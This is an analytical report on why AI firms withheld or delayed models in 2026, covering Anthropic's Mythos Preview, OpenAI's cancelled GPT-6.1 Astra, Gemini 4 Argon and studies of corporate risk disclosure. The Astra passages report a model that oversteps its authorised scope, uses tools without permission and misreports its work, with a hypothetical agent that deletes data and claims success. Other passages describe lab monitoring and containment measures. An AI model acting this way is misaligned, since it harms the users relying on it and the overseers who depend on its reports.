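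In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said Google had failed to give coding enough priority. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. This is related to the replacement effect, but here the old business seems to have diverted attention from a new product rather than given Google a reason to suppress it. The engineers were anonymous, and people working 60-hour weeks on a late model may judge its planners harshly. Google did acknowledge that it needed to improve at coding.

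On 10 August Google still said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing. A day later IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Google announced a Gemini 4 model at the end of October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it the company's strongest model and advertised its cybersecurity skills and capacity for long tasks. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

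Bloomberg's July report sent Alphabet's shares down by nearly 3%, according to Reuters, and by 4.7% at one point that day, according to 杨. The shares had also fallen over Bard's mistake in 2023, but this time investors were reacting to a late model. Delaying a model to avoid an embarrassing launch therefore doesn't necessarily protect a company's market value.

### Meta's retreat from downloadable weights

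Meta had been the strongest supporter of downloadable weights among the large American firms. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in a public essay that open models were good for developers, for the world and for Meta. Unlike its closed competitors, he wrote, Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and outside developers would improve the tools it used.

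By mid-2025, Mark Zuckerberg had become more guarded about open releases. In a letter on "personal superintelligence", published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta had to consider whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He still expected the company to release some leading open models.

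The safety reason is reasonable in principle, because a company can't take back weights once it has released them, and this matters more as models become more capable. But in his letter, Zuckerberg didn't name any test that a Meta model had failed or any level of ability at which the company would stop publishing weights. His argument about size was more concrete, and it applied to Behemoth, the largest model Meta had announced.

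Two weeks before the letter, the *New York Times* had reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory were discussing whether to drop Behemoth and develop a closed model instead. Meta said then that its position on open models had not changed. According to the newspaper, the discussion followed a disappointing model and took place while Meta was spending very heavily on researchers and data centres. Safety is therefore unlikely to have been the only consideration, though executives who wanted to earn more from their models could also have worried about misuse.

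In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the laboratory's first model, without downloadable weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. IT之家 reported that by August Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had ranked its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, above Google's best available Gemini model. Withholding the weights protects against some misuse and also stops competitors from copying the model directly, so the release alone is not enough to tell which purpose mattered more.

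### How these delays differ from safety refusals

Companies often had better figures for the commercial cases than for the safety refusals. Apple had a success rate and OpenAI had a survey of its users, but Google gave no figures for bias when it withheld Imagen, and OpenAI did not measure the danger of copied voices when it restricted Voice Engine. One reason is that companies routinely measure whether a product works and whether customers want it. Harm is harder to measure before release, especially when it depends on what a few malicious users will do, so the lack of a figure is weak evidence that a safety concern was insincere.

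Most of the commercial figures were also leaked. Companies had announced Siri's new features and Gemini 3.5 Pro to attract customers and investors, so they had little reason to publish the poor results. By contrast, the companies that withheld Imagen and VASA-1 volunteered their reasons, which made them look responsible.

The people in charge were also different. Executives responsible for building the products gave Apple's and Amazon's explanations, and Zuckerberg himself spoke for Meta. None of the reports on Siri, Alexa or Behemoth describes a review panel voting against a launch, as Google's lending committee did in 2020. Gemini 3.5 Pro is less clear, because the "layers of stakeholders" in Bloomberg's report may have included safety reviewers. DeepMind staff did review papers before publication, but the scientists said these reviewers judged commercial value as well as scientific merit.

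A public launch date can also help show whether a firm meant to release a product. Apple and Google had told customers roughly when to expect their products, which suggests that they meant to release them and failed. Google never promised a date for LaMDA, and Microsoft said from the start that it had no plans to make VASA-1 a product. A safety problem can still stop a release after a firm has promised a date, as when Microsoft withdrew Recall days before it was due.

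Apple ended its delay by turning to another company's model, Amazon by finding a way to charge for its assistant, and Google by moving on to a new generation of Gemini. Each change dealt with quality or cost, but Google put Imagen 2 in its chatbot without showing that it had fixed the bias it cited in 2022.

It seems that competition can lead a company to release a model that its reviewers consider unsafe, or to hold back one that its engineers consider safe but second-rate. After ChatGPT's success, Google accepted a higher risk of harmful or false answers and released Bard. In 2026, better coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the standard for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Google kept working on the model.

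## Danger thresholds and the models withheld in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published a policy on when they would hold back a model because it was too dangerous. Within six months that year, three of the four restricted or cancelled a leading model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to security experts. Little of this followed from the written policies. Anthropic said its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI cancelled its model over faults for which its policy sets no limit.

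### How the written policies work

Each policy starts from one or more **danger thresholds**, which are levels of capability, written down in advance, at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*). It reaches the upper level, "Critical", if it could open up new ways of causing severe harm.

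OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development. A thief could steal such a model before launch, or the model could do damage inside the company.

OpenAI combines automated tests with more detailed expert reviews to determine which level a model has reached, and the result is often a judgment call. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results. Nobody had proved that the model was that dangerous, but under OpenAI's policy a serious suspicion was enough to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

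A committee of OpenAI employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that this does not raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI's policy thus allows the kind of adjustment that the incumbent made in the earlier worked example. The condition about overall risk does limit OpenAI, but it is perhaps easy to meet, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first.

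Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses danger thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, called the framework an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin. Google still relies mainly on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

Meta's February 2025 framework was stricter in one respect. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would not release one that gave attackers significant help. But a model would not meet the "uniquely" condition if attackers could already do the same thing with another company's model, so Meta's rule also becomes weaker when competitors release such models.

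### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised more than the others. Semafor summarised earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without that pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

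GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two arguments for the change. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research on the best models. The second is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models fell just short of a threshold, because admitting that a model had reached one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

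The second argument is more interesting because it applies to every policy of this kind, including OpenAI's. A company that tests its own models against its own limits always has some reason to pass them. But dropping the penalty is the remedy that burdens the company least, and there are others, such as having an outside body do the testing. The first argument has a more obvious weakness, which is that the pledge to pause was valuable because it applied even when competitors weren't pausing.

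The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would need at certain thresholds, publishes a roadmap of its own safety work and issues regular Risk Reports, with a procedure for external review. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

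### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and release decision, the company was worried enough to arrange a 24-hour review before most of its staff could use the model, which it had never done before. Reviewers checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended, and in particular whether it might damage Anthropic's own computer systems. The model passed, and Anthropic opened an early version for internal use on 24 February.

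Anthropic published the policy without the pledge that same day. It already knew that Mythos Preview was probably a large step forward when it gave up its promise to stop, though a company is unlikely to rewrite a long policy because of a single model, and the arguments about competitors were older than this one.

One day is not much time to examine a model that will work on a company's internal systems. Anthropic reported that it found some problems in its safety processes only after staff had been using Mythos Preview, and that early internal versions took a few actions it considered problematic. It still judged the model the best aligned it had trained, but was concerned that a very capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

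Anthropic later decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about yet, so no fix exists. The model could help defenders find and repair these flaws, but Anthropic feared that general availability would also help attackers use them to break in.

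On 7 April, Anthropic therefore announced limited access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Under the programme's terms, some organisations that maintain important software could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy assessment in the card covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up research, but not hacking. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks it had assessed remained low, and that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. For research, the threshold is a model that can compress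 two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this, but said it was less confident of that than for any earlier model.

No published rule required what Anthropic did, so outsiders can't check the decision against an earlier commitment. The footnote counts in the company's favour, though, because Anthropic could have let readers assume that its new policy had worked as intended.

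### The public version, Fable 5

Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in a post on X that the company first had models of this class in February and did not make them generally available until stronger cyber safeguards were in place. In the post, which Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money or time.

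The Fable models have safeguards that block or limit what they do in risky areas, while vetted users get the Mythos version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two are the same underlying model in the current generation, 5.2. The safeguards make little difference to ordinary scientific work. On one test of such work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Microsoft had similarly limited VASA-1 before putting it in a product.

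The same page reports Anthropic's tests of how well its models rediscovered known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, found 78.3% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic was thus selling the public a model that, without its safeguards, was better at hacking than one it had restricted, and only those safeguards kept customers from using that ability.

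Defenders also had a fairly short head start. In October, six months after Project Glasswing was announced, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Six months is long enough to repair a browser, which updates itself, but many hospitals and factories take longer to replace old software.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks a model does without human help. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, that OpenAI had cancelled the launch.

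Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper two reasons. In safety tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting its work to them. It sometimes used outside tools or went beyond its task without asking permission, and it did not always tell the truth about what it had and had not done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the scores with Jain's explanation and that the newspaper did not name the tests.

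Suppose a small business asks such a model to delete duplicate entries from its customer list. The model also deletes some genuine customer records, changes a billing software setting nobody had mentioned, and reports that the job went smoothly. The owner might not discover the damage for weeks.

That would be a safety problem and would also make the model a bad product. Businesses pay for agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, to avoid checking every step. A model that misreports its work takes that advantage away. OpenAI's reputation was also at stake, because its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer. All the usual motives for withholding a model therefore applied here, except the wish to protect an older business. If anything, OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch, since it had planned the model for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

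Jain's two grounds, honesty and obedience, are not danger thresholds, because they concern what a model tends to do. The *Preparedness Framework* limits what a model can do in three fields. OpenAI apparently used a simpler standard, that a new model should not behave worse than the one it replaces. Staff can apply this standard without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable, but it depends entirely on how the previous model behaved.

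For the November release, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with at least part of the problem of scope. But in two honesty tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

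OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported its work badly, then released another that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in some tests of reporting. The two models' reporting failures may have differed greatly in severity. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than lying about a deletion, but without scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can measure the difference.

The cancellation also caused only a short delay. OpenAI had planned to launch the cancelled model in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, between two and six weeks later depending on the exact October date. Still, the company gave up a model that it had trained and scheduled, and it named a person and two test areas when it explained why. Google never gave that much detail about its refusals to release LaMDA.

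### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1. It gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing the model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote, "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The company said it would collect feedback from testers before making Argon widely available.

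The restriction lasted thirteen days. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Subscribers to two of Google's paid plans could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Argon has remained generally available, and in November Google added a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

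Thirteen days gives defenders little head start, because most organisations could not find and repair their software flaws in that time. It is long enough for experts to check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, which Google said it was designed to do. Google was probably using the time more to test its safeguards than to help defenders. It did widen defenders' access when it released the model, by expanding a cybersecurity programme called Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

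Google also had a commercial reason to end the restriction quickly. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters describing the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. A limited release let Google show it had a leading model while it finished preparing the public launch. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be true.

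In July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and repair software flaws, and offered it only to governments and trusted partners, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*. A company loses few customers by restricting a specialised security tool, but restricting Google's main model would keep it out of the company's search engine, Gemini app and cloud business.

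| Model | First access outside the company | Stated ground | Did a danger threshold require it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that maintain important software | Hacking ability | No, according to Anthropic | Mythos models for vetted users only; Fable models public since June |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Worse than its predecessor at keeping to its permissions and reporting its work | Apparently not | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra public since November |
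| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security experts and the US government | Misuse by hackers | Unclear | Public since 13 October |

### Orders from Washington

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to briefly suspend both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which the company had only just released. The government used export controls, which are legal limits on what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption and restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the government approved.

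Anthropic had already decided that the public could safely use Fable 5, so these weeks are not evidence of how cautious it was, though they may help explain later decisions. The government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. On 29 September, Google's and Anthropic's chief executives were among those who signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police the risks of their own systems. Google announced Argon's restricted release the next day and said it was voluntarily giving the government early access.

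It's hard to say how much of Argon's two-week restriction was Google's own idea, because Google had just watched the government switch off a competitor's products and had good reason to volunteer a restriction. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more independent, because Jain explained it entirely by the company's own tests.

### Amodei's pause on new releases

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several more delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They affect different stages of a model's life cycle, and some news coverage conflated them.

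- **Release.** Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, and pushed back some launches. The reason was its misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Amodei wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause has no end date.
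- **Internal use.** It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Training.** It had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.
- **Research.** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to make later ones more capable.

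The pause on releases follows from Anthropic's approach to Fable 5. If the public version of a model differs from the restricted one only in its safeguards, the company can't release a stronger model until it has stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided to wait because it found its classifiers inadequate, a reason that fits well with what it had already published about its products. As far as Amodei's description goes, this pause didn't come from a danger threshold either.

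Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly low.

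Both could be right. If a competitor is two months behind, six weeks is most of Anthropic's lead, and losing it may hurt the company badly. But the world gains only a few days of safety. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would do more, though it sounds more modest. If Anthropic kept it up through the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the two measures is more reliable than the numbers.

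Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology can do a great deal of good. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the pledge the company dropped in February, this statement includes no threshold or test.

### Is withholding a form of publicity?

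When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and people have said the same of Anthropic. Calling a model too dangerous to release flatters its makers. Mythos Preview made Anthropic look both more powerful and more responsible than its competitors, seven months before the company sold shares to the public.

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit. In his October post he wrote of Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Outsiders can't check the size of this loss, but it was somewhat smaller than it looks because vetted customers pay for Mythos. Version 5.2 costs them $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

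The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the AI companies, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision. He also objects to the company's strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that others will copy its good practices, but Mowshowitz argues that a leader also pushes everyone else to move faster.

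Publicity explains some of these cases better than others. The danger in Mythos Preview was real, judging by how soon a Chinese developer reached nearly the same level, although Anthropic is the source for that comparison. Publicity is a poor explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because news that a model deceives its users is bad advertising, and the news came out a day before thousands of developers expected to hear about new products. Publicity best explains the Gemini 4 Argon case, since Google got headlines about a model too powerful for the public and began selling it within two weeks. Even so, a short test with outside experts is worth doing.

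### Could a shortage of computing power explain it?

A company with too few chips to serve everyone has to limit access, and saying that only vetted partners may use a model sounds better than admitting it can't run the model for everyone. Cost has delayed other products, such as Amazon's new Alexa, so it is worth checking whether limited computing capacity explains the restrictions.

A shortage of computing power does not explain the present restrictions on Mythos. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so each answer should need about the same computing power, and Anthropic sells Fable to the general public. Keeping a few more customers away from Mythos would therefore save very little. The explanation does not fit Argon well either. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google offered the model at half price until the end of November, which would be strange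 if computing power were short. Google might have used the two weeks to prepare its servers, but companies do that before any product launch.

The explanation is most plausible for the spring of 2026. Between February and June, Anthropic could have been adding chips or making the model cheaper to run, as well as building safeguards. Amodei mentions only the safeguards in his account of those months. To test the explanation, outsiders would need to know how much capacity the company had in April and what Mythos Preview cost to run. The reason for the November pause is clearer, because Anthropic named the classifiers as the component that was not good enough.

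### Withheld models at work inside the companies

A company may use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for exactly six weeks when the company announced it. At Google, engineers who worked with Argon submitted over 35% more agent-written code and reversed almost a third fewer changes, and the Chrome team used it to reorganise part of the browser. An unreleased research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

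Withholding such a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop them from stealing it or stop the model from damaging systems inside the company. It also lets a few firms keep the most powerful tools for themselves. The commercial loss is smaller than it appears, since the company can use the model for its own research, as Stix and colleagues expected.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that the question had divided staff at both companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, perhaps with outside access only through products for particular fields such as science.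 Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

The report's sources are anonymous, some of them don't work at either company, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or several hundred. People who are alarmed are also more likely to call a journalist. But the companies did not choose to make this information public, as they do with an announcement, and it is consistent with Amodei's admission six days later that Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its models.

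Neither company disputed the substance of the objection. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the main point, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may hold back a model "even when it costs us".

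OpenAI and Anthropic had already changed how they supervise models at work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had new monitoring tools, which alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a system that stops a task when the model appears to be attacking or leaving its test environment. It had also cut most of the outgoing internet connections from its computing clusters and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Safety experts told the magazine that these steps were good but that more were needed.

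Measures like these address the internal danger more directly than any decision about release, but they are harder for outsiders to verify. Customers who would notice a withheld product can't see whether an alert reaches someone within half an hour, and only Anthropic's staff could tell if the company broke its 14-day wait.

Amodei has proposed two ways around this. The first is to let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. That would need a new law, and Lifland supports it, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else. The second is already under way. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, so people employed by other organisations can, for the first time, watch how it uses a model it has not released.

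## What filings, interviews and incident records show about motives

Most accounts of why a firm held back a model come from people who made the decision or opposed it. Researchers have also studied many companies by comparing their filings with recorded incidents, reading their public documents and interviewing their staff. These studies show which harms companies expect to cost them money and what happens to employees who try to delay a launch, though they don't directly address why a firm withheld a model.

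### Whose harm companies report to investors

Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can face legal liability if a filing is misleading, so executives have more reason to be careful in filings than in a blog post about responsible AI.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had directly or indirectly caused harm. The incidents came from three public databases and ran from January 2016 to September 2026. They sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check filings by a company involved from both before and after the incident.

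In half of these cases (950), the company mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In another 845, it mentioned the risk both before and after. Companies mentioned the risk only afterwards in 99 cases and only beforehand in seven.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

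Differences in the length of companies' risk lists don't fully explain this gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of the social harms had a prior warning by chance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whom the company described as harmed in the 951 incidents whose risk type appeared in a filing at some point. In 525 cases, at least one passage mentioned people or organisations affected by the AI system. In 365, the company named only itself, as the victim of fines, lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Among the 383 incidents where an AI system was unsafe or unreliable, the company named only itself in 245.

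SEC filings focus on risks to investors because that is what the SEC asks about, whatever executives privately worry about. This focus therefore doesn't prove that companies care only about themselves. An unreliable AI system is both a danger to users and a financial risk that companies acknowledge in these filings. Holding back an unreliable chatbot reduces both risks, so the decision alone can't show which one the reviewers had in mind.

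Harms to society are a better test of motives, because they seem to cost companies little. Google gave misinformation as one reason for withholding its image generator Imagen. Yet in 62 of 64 incidents involving disinformation or surveillance, the companies responsible had not listed that type of risk. Google may therefore have been sincere, since it probably didn't expect to pay for the harm it cited. But a reason given in a research paper carries much less legal risk than one given in a filing, so it is easier to give.

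Companies have become more forthcoming about risks. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

The study has a serious gap here because it leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases also depend on news coverage, and AI models did most of the sorting, although their labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100. Above all, incident databases record harm from systems in use, so they would not include any injury that withholding a model prevented.

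### The risks that large companies admit

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond SEC filings to 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

Many of these companies are banks, manufacturers or retailers. The 13 in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for the whole group. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination. Only two mentioned misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users, although OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar fault.

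None of the top 100 companies acknowledged that competition can push developers to release unsafe systems. Alphabet didn't either, although Google's internal slides after ChatGPT's release had described plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Companies have little to gain from admitting that a competitor has made them less careful, so their silence is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

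Saeri and colleagues compared companies' public statements with ratings from 272 experts and found no relationship between how severe a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. But a company can manage a risk without discussing it publicly. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, usually without linking it to a particular risk. The researchers also emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 that received the message responded.

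The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because it dates from December 2025 and covers only publicly traded companies. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so later statements may be more open.

### Staff who try to delay a launch

Interviews give a closer view of how decisions are made, but from far fewer people. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. One of its four authors worked at Google Research.

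The ethics staff said that colleagues were usually friendly and often wanted to help. But most of the ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. Hardly anyone at some companies knew the ethics staff existed. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company.

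When a review conflicted with a launch date, companies usually kept the date. Leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" if this meant getting in the way of a launch. At a company that earned money by keeping users engaged, one intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

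Several people also described personal risk. One man had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if something went wrong, and saw no protection for himself. Another former employee said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Many thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds and mentioned Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google followed a dispute over a paper on language models. Some employees will keep quiet if objecting can damage their careers, so people may have worried about a launch even when the documents record no objections.

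Hadley and colleagues' 2024 study of review boards found a similar conflict over money. Thirteen of its 17 practitioners named tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge, more than named any other. Seven said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. But two, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, partly to protect their reputation. Only eight of the 17 worked in industry, three of them in technology, so the study is weak evidence about Google or Microsoft.

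The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues shows that these complaints are common. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. The review can therefore show that researchers keep hearing about low priority and short deadlines, but not how often a deadline overrode a safety objection. It also draws on Hadley and colleagues' interviews, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

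Deng and colleagues found improvements, with studies since 2023 describing more specialised staff and more routine testing, whereas earlier ones often describe individuals improvising. In one early study, companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful bias, an instruction concerned almost entirely with brand risk.

The review also found that start-ups had more trouble supporting responsible AI work than large technology companies. When a start-up releases a chatbot that a large firm would hold back, the reason may be that the start-up has no staff responsible for raising objections.

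### Court exhibits, leaks and memories

The studies describe general conditions, so explaining why a firm withheld a particular model still depends on accounts of that case. These sources rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest evidence of motive.

1. Court exhibits and sworn testimony come first, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can challenge a witness. But lawyers choose evidence to win a particular case. Neither the antitrust findings against Google nor Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI explains a decision to withhold a model.

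2. Documents written at the time are nearly as good, since their authors didn't yet know how things would turn out. However, the person who leaks a document chooses which one to leak, and staff write what they think their managers will accept. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and said instead, "I'm here to help you make a better product." A memo from her might look like evidence of a quality problem even if she was worried about harm.

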